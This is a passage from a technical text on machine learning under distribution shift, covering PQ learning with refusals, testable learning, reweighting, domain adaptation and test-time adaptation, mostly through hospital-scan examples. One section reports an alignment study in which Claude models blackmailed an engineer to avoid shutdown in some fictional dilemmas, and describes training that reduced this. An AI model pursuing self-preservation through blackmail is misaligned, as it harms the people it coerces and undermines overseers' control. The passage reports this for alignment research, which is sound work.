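Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, or 20 for ε = 5%. The refusals therefore depend on few rules, and these never refuse a training example. By a counting argument like the one for classical learning, the classifier will refuse at most about d/(nε) of new inputs from the training distribution, ignoring logarithmic factors. The VC dimension d of the class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, because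 no interval can include two readings and leave out one between them.

A smaller ε thus means fewer errors but more refusals. The two limits are equal when ε = d/(nε), which gives ε = √(d/n).

A variant called URejectron uses no labels. In each round it looks for two rules that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and it refuses the inputs where they disagree. Developers can combine it with any separately trained classifier, including one with more than two classes. But the search is harder, and it can refuse inputs unnecessarily. In the blood-marker example, suppose many test patients have readings near 48. The labels at 42 and 55 show that these patients are ill, so Rejectron answers. URejectron ignores the labels, so it can compare an interval from 47 to 49 with one that contains no readings. The two agree on every training reading and disagree near 48, so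 URejectron refuses to classify those patients.

### How much data the guarantee needs

With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron refuses at most a fraction ε* of the training distribution and errs on at most 2ε* of the test distribution, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For intervals and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

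| Training examples n | Refusals on P_train | Errors on P_test |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |

If the test data are not shifted and some rule in the class is perfect, the error of ordinary learning falls in proportion to d/n. A hundred times as much data then divides the error by 100, compared with 10 under PQ learning.

No algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general. In a version of Goldwasser and colleagues' proof with concrete numbers, the training distribution covers 80,000 equally common kinds of input. Two kinds are positive, and both belong to a known group of 400. The test data contain only those 400. A sample of 10,000 training examples includes about 47 of them, which leaves 353 whose labels are unknown. Refusing all 353 rejects 353/80,000, or 0.44%, of the training distribution. Answering "negative" misclassifies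 an average of 0.44% of the test distribution, because each positive kind has an 88% chance of being among the 353. Answering "positive" is wrong nearly every time. The refusal rate on the training distribution plus the error rate on the test distribution is therefore at least about 0.44%, while d/n is 0.02%. More unlabelled test inputs would not help, since the kinds that appear in the test data are already known.

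The guarantee weakens much more when no rule is perfect. Let η now be the most that the best available rule can err on either the training or test distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then guarantee a total of errors and refusals below √(η/8).

Suppose ten rare kinds of scan each make up 1% of the training data, and the archive labels all of them "healthy". In use, the hospital sees only these ten kinds, equally often, and one of them shows pneumonia. A rule that calls only that kind "pneumonia" disagrees with 1% of the training labels and makes no errors on the test data. But the learner can't tell which kind it is, so a 1% error in the training labels leads to a 10% loss whether it refuses all ten kinds or calls them all "healthy". Refusing them means refusing 10% of the training distribution, and calling them "healthy" is wrong on 10% of the test distribution.

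Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the √η limit, but with that factor, its guarantee for η = 1% and unlimited data still allows errors on about 30% of test inputs and refusals on about 57% of training inputs. Developers also need to know η to set Λ, which must be much lower than n + 1 here. Random label flips are less harmful, because developers can first use a larger sample to correct the labels and then run Rejectron as usual.

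### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, an adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256.

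The experiments used the most basic form of URejectron, with a single round. This amounts to training a domain classifier to distinguish training images from test images, then refusing to label the images that look most like test images. With a suitable threshold, it had low error on both test sets and refused few ordinary letters.

The comparison method, SelectiveNet, is a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to refuse. Its error rate was 0.8% on the set with capitals and 77% on the set with repeated mistakes. The 77% presumably covers only the repeated letters, since the other half of that set was ordinary. The rate was this high even though SelectiveNet refused 21% of ordinary letters.

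These tests were easy in one respect, because a domain classifier can readily recognise capitals and thousands of near-copies. But a domain classifier that can draw only one straight boundary can't separate a dense cluster of errors in the middle of the training data from the data around it. The full algorithms can, because two straight boundaries in slightly different positions disagree on the narrow region between them.

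*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies Rejectron to a harder problem, in which a system imitates an expert over many steps and the environment then changes. Rejectron runs separately for each step, and the system stops at the first situation it refuses. The permitted error has to cover all the steps together, so a task with ten times as many steps needs about a hundred times as many examples per step.

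### Accepting or rejecting the whole test sample

The search in step 2 of Rejectron can take impossibly long even for linear rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a coarser guarantee that efficient algorithms can meet in more cases. The algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and it either accepts or rejects the whole test sample. It must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

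- Soundness: if it accepts, it returns a classifier with an error of at most ε on the test distribution.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

An algorithm that always rejects would be sound but not complete. The algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a normal one, but assume nothing about the test distribution.

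One way to test the sample is to measure how much of it falls where the training data don't determine the answer. Suppose each input has two measurements, and its true label depends on which side of a straight line through the origin it falls. The training data fix the line's direction to within 1 degree, so only inputs within 1 degree of the fitted line are in doubt. This region covers 4 of the 360 degrees, so it contains about 1.1% of the training inputs if those are spread evenly in all directions. The algorithm can accept a large test sample if 0.8% of it falls in this region, because the error is then at most about 0.8%, but it should reject the sample if 30% does.

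Another method compares moments, the averages of products of up to k measurements. The algorithm rejects the test sample if any of its moments differs noticeably from the training value. Otherwise, it predicts with a polynomial fitted to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs therefore nearly agree on a test sample with the same moments. To extend this to the true rule, the proof needs sandwiching polynomials, as learning under heavy contamination does.

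For some classes, certifying the result is far harder than learning. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that testable learning of monotone rules on d yes/no features takes time at least 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0, whereas ordinary learning takes about 2^√d. The same lower bound holds for learning these rules under heavy contamination.

The choice between the two guarantees depends on what the hospital can do with a refusal. If 1% of scans are side views, a PQ learner can refuse those and answer the rest, whereas a testable learner may reject the whole month's scans. A certificate for the whole sample is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model at a new site. A PQ learner can also provide that certificate, by accepting the sample if it refuses only a few inputs.

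The reverse also holds if the algorithms must work for every training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any testable learner into a PQ learner. Each time the testable learner rejects, it has detected a difference between the two samples. The conversion uses many such rejections to divide the inputs into regions. The resulting PQ learner declines to answer in regions that contain almost only test inputs, and uses the testable learner's classifier in regions where that learner accepts. In regions that contain almost only training inputs, it can give any answer, because few test inputs fall there.

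PQ learning of linear rules was already thought to be intractable without assumptions about the training inputs, and this equivalence implies the same for testable learning. However, Klivans, Patel and colleagues found that an efficient PQ learner for linear rules exists if it can obtain the correct labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the test data.

### Tolerance and speed since 2024

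The moment test can reject a sample over a trivial change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first testable learners that must accept when the total variation distance is at most a constant times ε. Rather than equal moments, they require only that no squared polynomial has a much higher average on the test sample than in training. If one does, the algorithm removes the inputs where that squared polynomial is largest, much like the polynomial filter for corrupted training data. The same idea gave the first PQ learners whose running time is not exponential in the number of measurements, for linear rules and several other classes.

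*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning faster for several classes. One is DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions such as "fever and cough, or low oxygen". For formulas of size s on d random yes/no features, the running time fell from about d^√s to d^O(log² s). With s = 1,000,000 and hidden factors ignored, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 190, but the algorithm is still far too slow for any computer.

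They also improved the error limit for the case where no rule is perfect. Suppose the best rule errs on 1% of each distribution, and no rule does better in training. If the developers allow refusals on 20% of the training distribution, the limit on test errors is 1% + (1% + 1%)/20%, or 11%, plus ε. If they allow only 10%, the limit rises to 21% plus ε.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) addressed a different weakness. When no rule is perfect, the standard guarantee for testable learning allows about three times the best rule's error, even if nothing has shifted. If the best rule errs on 5% of inputs, the algorithm may accept and return a classifier that errs on 15%.

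Stavropoulos proposes a stricter condition for accepting. For every rule f in the class, the share of test inputs on which the classifier disagrees with f must be at most f's training error plus ε. Checking this requires no test labels. The classifier can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f itself is wrong, so

test error ≤ training error of f + test error of f + ε

In the example, this lowers the limit from 15% to 10%, plus ε. An algorithm that meets the new condition can be converted efficiently into one that matches the best rule's 5% when there is no shift. The stricter condition therefore makes testable learning at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect rules.

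### When refusing is the wrong remedy

A refusal helps only if someone can deal with the refused case. It also doesn't help when the correct answers change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images after the law has changed. The images may look exactly as before, so the algorithm has no basis for refusing them.

Refusals can also fall mostly on one group of people. Suppose 95% of training patients belong to group A and 5% to group B, and the classifier refuses 2% of the training distribution. Those refusals could all be patients in group B, in which case the classifier refuses 40% of that group and nobody in group A. If the two groups are equally common at a new hospital, it might refuse 20% of patients there, all from group B. The PQ guarantee permits this because it limits refusals only on average over the training distribution.

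Goldwasser and colleagues warn against PQ learning when the training data underrepresent some groups of people. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. Declining to answer might spare people some harmful errors, but it could also withhold correct answers and give developers an excuse not to collect representative data. Goldwasser and colleagues would rather developers collected more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases didn't use machine learning at all.

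The experiments on letters do not show how much refusal rates differ between groups of patients in practice. A hospital can measure the difference itself without any diagnoses, but it needs enough patients from each group, just as a trusted sample needs enough examples of rare classes.

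## Adapting when the whole test population has changed

Refusing unusual inputs works when they are rare. If a hospital replaces all its scanners, every new image differs from the training images, and a sensitive detector might flag 90% of the new ones. Radiologists would then have to read the flagged scans themselves. Most of those scans show ordinary patients with familiar diseases, so the hospital needs a model that can read the new images.

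Domain adaptation fits a model to the new population (the target) using labelled data from the old one (the source) and usually unlabelled data from the target. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) guards against many possible populations, whereas adaptation aims at one that the developers have already sampled. According to Tamang and colleagues, adaptation assumes that the new inputs overlap with the old ones. Adaptation methods also differ in which link between inputs and labels they assume is unchanged.

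### Covariate shift: reweighting the archive

Under covariate shift, the archive has the right answers for each kind of patient but the wrong mix of patients. Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving each training example the weight

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x)

The justification takes one line of algebra. The expected loss in use is a sum over inputs and labels, and P(y|x) is the same in both populations, so

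Σ P_test(x) P(y|x) ℓ(θ, x, y) = Σ P_train(x) P(y|x) · w(x) ℓ(θ, x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so the developers can estimate it from the archive without labels from the new hospital.

Suppose 30% of patients in the archive are over 70, compared with 60% at the new hospital. Each older patient gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each younger one 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57. If a model errs on 15% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, its error on the archive is 8%. The weighted error is 0.3 × 2 × 15% + 0.7 × 0.57 × 5%, or 11%, which is the model's true error at the new hospital.

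Nobody can write down P_train(x) or P_test(x) for images, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio. If the developers train the classifier on equal numbers of old and new scans, a scan with an estimated probability c of being new gets a weight of c/(1 − c). For example, c = 0.8 gives a weight of 4.

Weighting makes estimates less precise, because a few examples then count for a lot. Suppose one group makes up 5% of a 10,000-scan archive and half of the new population. Its 500 scans get a weight of 10, and the other 9,500 get 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

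(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective sample size is about 1,900. If the loss varies equally in both groups, the weighted average is as uncertain as a plain average over 1,900 scans. For an error rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

The method fails when the archive lacks a type of patient that the new hospital treats. If 20% of the new hospital's patients are children and the archive has none, reweighting the adult scans cannot account for them. A model that errs on 10% of adults and 50% of children would have an error rate of 18% at the new hospital, but the weighted estimate would be 10%. If the archive has ten children, the formula works, but each child gets a weight of 200 and the effective size of the whole archive falls to about 250. Developers often cap the weights to avoid this. A cap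 of 20 would make the estimate much steadier, but children would count for 2% of the total instead of 20%.

A new scanner is an extreme case of poor coverage. If the domain classifier separates the old images from the new ones perfectly, the two sets don't overlap, and the estimated weights are useless.

Weights also have less effect on flexible models. A simple model can't fit every kind of patient well, so the weights affect which kinds it fits best. A large network may fit every training example, which brings the weighted loss close to zero whatever the weights are. In *Contextures*, a thesis on how models learn representations, Zhai (2025) concludes that reweighting samples usually does not work as expected under distribution shift.

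### Label shift: correcting the class proportions

Under label shift, each class looks the same as before, so a classifier's error rates within each class don't change. The developers can measure these rates on held-out scans from the archive.

Suppose the classifier correctly flags a fraction t = 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags f = 10% of healthy patients. If a fraction π of the new patients have pneumonia, the fraction that it calls positive is

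q = tπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

If the classifier labels 34% of the new scans positive, the true share of positives is (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 30%. This calculation requires no new diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues extend the method to many classes by solving one such equation for each class.

The developers can then use the estimate in two ways. If half the training patients had pneumonia, the developers can retrain the model with a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 on each pneumonia case and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 on each healthy one. Or, if the model's outputs are accurate probabilities for the archive, they can keep the model and correct its outputs. An output of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by 0.6/1.4 gives 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance of pneumonia.

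The classifier need not be accurate, but t and f must differ clearly, because the formula divides by the gap between them. With 1,000 new scans, q has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by the gap of 0.8 gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for π. If the classifier flagged 55% of pneumonia cases and 45% of healthy patients, the gap would be only 0.1, and the same number of scans would give π a standard error of about 16 points.

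The estimate becomes unreliable when some inputs belong to neither class. Suppose 20% of the new scans are side views, and 30% of the front views show pneumonia. The classifier calls 34% of the front views positive, but it could call any share of the side views positive.

| Side views called positive | All scans called positive | Estimated share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 21.5% |
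| 34% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 47.2% | 46.5% |

The true share stays at 30% of front views. The formula gives a clear warning only when q falls below 10% or above 90%, since π would then be negative or above 1. A better check uses the full distribution of the classifier's scores. Under label shift, this distribution must be a mixture of the archive's score distributions for ill and healthy patients. The check would catch side views with unusual scores but miss those with ordinary scores.

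### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Many real changes fit neither pattern. Besides the bound that uses total variation distance, Ben-David and colleagues proved one that also covers any change between two populations but depends on the class of rules. For every rule h in that class,

test error of h ≤ training-population error of h + D + λ

The developers can estimate the first term from held-out source data. The second term, D, measures the difference between the two populations that this class of rules can detect. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. D usually appears in the literature as half of the "HΔH-divergence". The third term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves.

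The proof uses the rule h* that achieves this lowest sum. On the test population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Moving from test to training inputs changes their disagreement rate by at most D. On the training population, h and h* can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. With a training-population error of 5%, a D of 8% and a λ of 3%, the test error is at most 16%.

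D is never larger than the total variation distance and may be much smaller, because it ignores differences that no rule in the class can use. For example, if the rules use only a dog's shape, differences in the backgrounds of the dog photographs don't count towards D. Developers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs by searching for two rules that agree on one population and disagree on the other. Such pairs are easy to find for a large network, so D may be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

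Estimating λ is different because λ depends on the test error of every candidate rule. Suppose the only input is a scan's average brightness, a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and each rule predicts pneumonia above some threshold. The equipment happens to produce only even values in the archive and only odd values at the new hospital, spread over the same range. In the archive, every scan above 500 shows pneumonia and no other scan does.

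Two thresholds disagree only about the scans between them, and those scans make up nearly the same share of both populations, so D is almost zero. The covariate shift assumption also holds automatically, because no brightness value occurs in both populations. But the odd-valued scans might follow the same threshold or the exact opposite rule. The archive's rule has a test error of 0% and λ is 0 in the first case, and the error is 100% and λ is 1 in the second. The developers have the same data either way. Nobody would expect the labels to flip between neighbouring values, but that expectation comes from knowledge of scans and disease, not from the two samples.

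Ben-David and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Without test labels, no algorithm can guarantee success unless D and λ are both small, even under covariate shift. They also constructed pairs of problems with identical available data where importance weighting greatly helps on one problem and does great harm on the other.

With a small random sample of labelled new scans, the developers can avoid the problem by measuring the model's test error directly, without knowing D or λ.

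### Aligning the features

The bound suggests a remedy for the new scanners. If the developers can find image features that look the same for both scanners and still identify pneumonia, D will be small for rules based on those features.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) look for such features by training three parts together.

1. A feature extractor converts each scan into a list of numbers.
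2. A diagnostic classifier predicts the diagnosis from those numbers, using the labelled source scans.
3. A domain classifier predicts from the same numbers whether a scan is old or new.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the extractor to help the diagnostic classifier and hinder the domain classifier.

Step 4 only requires changing a sign. The algorithm computes the change to the extractor that would help the domain classifier, then makes the opposite change. Researchers call this gradient reversal.

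Other methods compare the two sets of features directly. CORAL penalises differences between their means and covariances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applies a function φ to every feature vector and penalises the squared distance between the two averages,

‖ average of φ(s) over source scans − average of φ(t) over target scans ‖²

With a Gaussian kernel, φ captures the full shape of a distribution, so in theory the distance is zero only if the two sets of features have the same distribution.

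Alignment can make D small and λ large at the same time. Suppose half the archive patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the new ones, and the developers align the features perfectly. A classifier that makes no errors on the archive labels half of its scans positive. The new scans have the same distribution of features, so it labels half of those positive too. Only 10% of the new patients have pneumonia, so it must misclassify at least 40% of them, even though the source error is zero and the domain classifier does no better than chance.

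### Adapting while the model is in use

Alignment requires the source data during adaptation, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sharing. Test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and the stream of new, unlabelled inputs. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) describe three common versions in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*.

Tent makes the model more confident about each new batch by minimising the average entropy of its predictions. A prediction with class probabilities p has entropy −Σ p ln p, which is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 prediction. Tent adjusts only the scale and offset settings of the network's normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing between other layers.

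Tent trains a model to lower the entropy of its predictions, on the reasoning that confident predictions are more often right. But a model that gives every scan a 100% chance of pneumonia has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so training without constraints can produce such a model.

To prevent this collapse, SHOT adds a term that rewards varied predictions across the whole target dataset. It keeps the final classifier fixed and retrains the feature extractor, partly on the model's own predicted labels. With two classes, the reward for variety is greatest when the predictions split evenly, so if only 10% of the new patients are ill, it pushes the model to label too many of them ill.

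T3A builds a template for each class, without gradient training, by averaging the features of new inputs that the model confidently assigns to that class. It then classifies each input by how well its features match the templates.

Bar and colleagues' protected method builds on their betting scheme for detecting shifts. It makes the model about as confident on new scans as it was on source scans, rather than as confident as possible.

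1. Find the new scan's rank u among the held-out source scans, as in the betting scheme, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty.
2. Use the current betting rate ε to calculate a corrected rank, u − εu(1 − u)/2.
3. Look up the source entropy at the corrected rank. This is the target entropy.
4. Adjust the model slightly to bring its entropy for the new scan closer to the target.

If u = 0.9 and ε = 1, the corrected rank is 0.855, so the model should become a little more confident. If the bets have produced no evidence of a shift, ε is close to zero, the target nearly equals the current entropy, and the model hardly changes.

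Bar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally common classes of points, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0 and classifies 84% of points correctly. With no shift, minimising the entropy moved the boundary until the classifier gave every point the same label, while entropy matching left it close to 0. When every point moved up by 1, the accuracy of the old boundary dropped to about 74%. Entropy matching essentially restored the original accuracy, while entropy minimisation again gave every point the same label.

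The protection depends on the form of the shift, because Bar and colleagues assume the new inputs are altered versions of ordinary source inputs, such as blurred photographs. If a hospital starts receiving more patients whose scans are truly ambiguous, the model should become less confident, and matching the old entropies would make it overconfident.

### What adaptation adds to good pretraining

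Adaptation methods can greatly improve accuracy when a network is trained from scratch on a small labelled dataset. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports tests of such networks on Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects. With webcam pictures as the test data, DANN raised accuracy from 29% to 63% when the training pictures came from a digital SLR camera, but only from 10% to 16% when they came from online shops.

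Most developers start from a pretrained network instead, which makes plain ERM harder to beat. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) compared seven kinds of method on eight datasets with realistic shifts. Most did no better than ERM, although they had extra unlabelled data. On tissue slides from a new hospital, ERM classified 82% correctly, CORAL 78% and DANN 68%. Pretraining on the unlabelled slides before ordinary supervised training did best, with 91%.

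In the same study, labels improved accuracy far more than unlabelled images did. On satellite images from later years, ERM had an accuracy of 34.8% in its worst region, and the best method with extra unlabelled images reached 37.8%. When Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM with the true labels for those same images, it reached 58.7%.

Pretrained networks have improved since then. In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of adapting DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. DANN and CORAL used unlabelled test images. "Frozen" means only a small classifier on top of DINOv3 learned from the labels. Scores are out of 100, and F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.

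| Method | Animals at new camera sites (F1) | Satellite images (accuracy, worst group) | Proteins in cells (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by ERM | 43.4 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
| DANN | 38.5 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| CORAL | 38.5 | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| Frozen DINOv3 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 42.2 |
| Further training without labels | 50.0 | 48.4 | 60.0 |
| FINO | 52.9 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

Alignment scored more than 5 points higher than fine-tuning on the satellite images but about 5 points lower on the animals, where leaving the pretrained network unchanged was better than either. Gardès and colleagues' method, FINO, continues the network's label-free training on source images and also uses records that come with them, such as the region or time of day. It trains the features to reflect or suppress that information, depending on the record. FINO uses no test images, so its success doesn't depend on adapting to a particular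 new population.

In a smaller study, *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on consumer reviews and tested them on financial news. For classifiers built on a small general-purpose language model, combining DANN and MMD raised the F1 score from 0.31 to 0.64. For those built on FinBERT, a model already trained on financial text, DANN lowered it from 0.90 to 0.80. On film reviews, which resemble consumer reviews, no method made much difference. Tran and colleagues infer that alignment is useful when pretraining did not cover the new domain. The rule is plausible, but it needs a larger test because the financial test set had only 93 items.

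Test-time adaptation has a similarly uneven record. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), SHOT raised the score on tissue slides from 62.3 to 80.3 but cut the score on a test of toxic online comments from 55.4 to 13.9. Tent left both scores almost unchanged. If anything, these results overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose the best settings for each method using test results. On brain recordings, Lee and colleagues found that adaptation often made results worse, especially with gradient-based methods. Of the three methods, only T3A had an average gain at every level of shift.

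Choosing a better pretrained model can help more than adapting a weaker one. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared test-time methods for models that match images to text. On ten datasets of fairly specific categories, such as flowers and aircraft, an older CLIP model scored 55.8% without adaptation and at most 59.4% with it. SigLIP, a later model, scored 73.9% without adaptation. Only one of the seven methods tested on SigLIP improved that score, by 0.2 points, though several gained 3 or 4 points on variants of the ImageNet photo collection.

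Newer methods still improve results in some cases. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) adapted a CLIP model to a few images from each new camera and reached an F1 score of 39.2 on the animal photographs, compared with 35.2 for ERM on the same network. The frozen DINOv3 in the table scored higher than both, but it is a larger network and the two studies used somewhat different procedures.

Published gains also tend to overstate what a hospital would get, because the hospital has to choose a method and its settings without test labels. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reports a gain of 9.4 points for DANN over a pretrained network on a revised version of Office-31, but it uses the highest test accuracy reached during training, and a developer without test labels can't tell when to stop training to get that accuracy.

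Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing a model without test labels in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. They trained ten adaptation methods with various settings on brain scans and chest X-rays, and saved many versions of each model. The best version, chosen with test labels, averaged 90.8% accuracy. Choosing the version with the lowest source error gave 80.7%, and the best existing label-free criterion gave 81.5%. Their own criterion, which picks the version that agrees most with a combined vote of promising candidates, gave 84.5%. That is still 6.3 points below the best version, a larger gap than many of the gains that adaptation papers report.

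A team with a new population should therefore first test a good pretrained model, without adaptation, on a small labelled sample from that population. The team can then use the same sample to check whether adaptation helps.

### Fitting the test without fixing the problem

Labelled examples from a new population can also mislead developers if that population is narrower than the one they care about. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic tested its language model, Claude, in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases.

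The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the training answers to include careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model had adapted to one kind of dilemma, the only kind the test measured. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test is then less likely to reveal a problem that remains.

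A dataset that looked less like the test worked better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues think the conversations worked because they teach the reasons for good behaviour, which apply in more situations than the actions themselves. Much of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. Without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate on the original test was 19%, hardly better than before training.

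## Corrupted training data and shifted test data at the same time

Domain adaptation usually treats the source labels as correct, and filters for corrupted training data usually assume that future inputs will follow the clean distribution. But both problems can occur together, as in backdoor attacks, or in a hospital where a tenth of the archive is mislabelled and the scanners are replaced after training. Applying one remedy after the other can go wrong, because a filter may delete the few scans that resemble those from the new scanners, and a method that protects rare scans may concentrate on the mislabelled ones.

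### A definition that covers both

Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness*, measure both problems from the clean distribution P*. For some distance d between distributions, P_train lies within δ₁ of P* and P_test lies within δ₂ of it. The robust loss of a model h is its worst expected loss within a given radius:

L(h, δ) = max over Q with d(P*, Q) ≤ δ of E_Q ℓ(h, z)

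Let R(δ) be the lowest robust loss that any model in the class achieves at radius δ. An algorithm is train-and-test robust if, given enough data from any permitted P_train, it probably returns a model whose robust loss at radius δ₂ is at most a constant times R(δ₂), plus a small error. This standard is demanding because finding the model that achieves R(δ₂) would require knowing P*.

Under fairly general conditions, the developers can come close to it by choosing the model ĥ with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within δ₁ + δ₂ of P_train. The triangle inequality then gives a guarantee in three steps.

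1. Every permitted P_test is within δ₂ of P*, which is within δ₁ of P_train. So P_test is within δ₁ + δ₂ of P_train, and the loss of ĥ in use is at most its worst-case loss in training.
2. Every distribution in the training search is within δ₁ + δ₂ of P_train, and therefore within 2δ₁ + δ₂ of P*. The model that achieves R(2δ₁ + δ₂) thus has a worst-case training loss of at most R(2δ₁ + δ₂).
3. The procedure chose ĥ because no model has a lower worst-case training loss. Its loss in use is therefore at most R(2δ₁ + δ₂).

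The training error δ₁ counts twice because the developers don't know which way the corruption moved the data, so their search also covers distributions on the far side of P_train. The proof assumes unlimited data and computing time.

### An example with a margin

Suppose a model reduces each scan to a score. In the clean distribution, half the patients are healthy, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 40, and half are ill, with scores spread evenly from 60 to 100. Each candidate rule predicts illness when the score is above some threshold. Let d be the longest distance that any score has to move to turn one distribution into another. This is W∞, a variant of Wasserstein distance that uses the longest move instead of the average one.

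Miscalibrated machines may have moved the archive's scores by up to 3 and may do the same to future scores, so δ₁ = δ₂ = 3 and 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 9. A threshold of 50 makes no errors even if every score moves by 9, so R(9) = 0 and worst-case training makes no errors either.

Ordinary training gives no such guarantee. If the fault raised every archive score by 3, any threshold between 43 and 63 fits the archive perfectly, and the developers might get 62. If future scores are then 3 too low, this threshold misses the one in eight ill patients whose clean scores are below 65. Worst-case training at radius 6 allows only thresholds between 49 and 57, all of which work on the future scores.

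The guarantee weakens quickly as the displacement grows.

| Displacement δ₁ = δ₂ | 2δ₁ + δ₂ | Guaranteed error | Best error with P* known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 18 | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 27 | 42.5% | 0% |

A rule that ignores the scan errs on 50% of patients, so the last guarantee is worth very little.

Awasthi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. Displacement hurts some linear rules much more than others, and the algorithm relies on this. Suppose a scan has 10,000 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary can move each one by up to 0.01. If a rule uses only one measurement, its score moves by at most 0.01. A rule with the same overall variance that weights all the measurements equally gives each a weight of 0.01, so the small moves can add up to 1. Even if both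 rules are perfect on clean data, the adversary can change the answer for 0.8% of cases under the first and 68% under the second.

The algorithm therefore searches only among rules whose absolute weights have a small sum. This restriction also limits how much displaced training data can affect the search. The rule it finds has a robust loss within a constant factor of the best, provided that the training displacement is at most some fixed fraction of the displacement at test time.

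### Where the guarantee fails

The theorem extends robustness at test time to training time as well, but robustness to corrupted training data alone does not protect against shifted test data. Suppose the hospital traces and corrects every error in its archive, then picks a threshold of 41. That threshold classifies every clean score correctly, so the corruption has done no harm. But if future scores rise by 3, it misclassifies every healthy patient with a clean score above 38, which is 5% of healthy patients. If the healthy and ill scores met at 50, with no gap, no threshold could withstand any displacement, however well the hospital had cleaned its data.

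The bound is also no help in choosing between models when R(2δ₁ + δ₂) is infinite. This happens with squared loss and total variation distance, because replaced scans can have arbitrarily extreme values.

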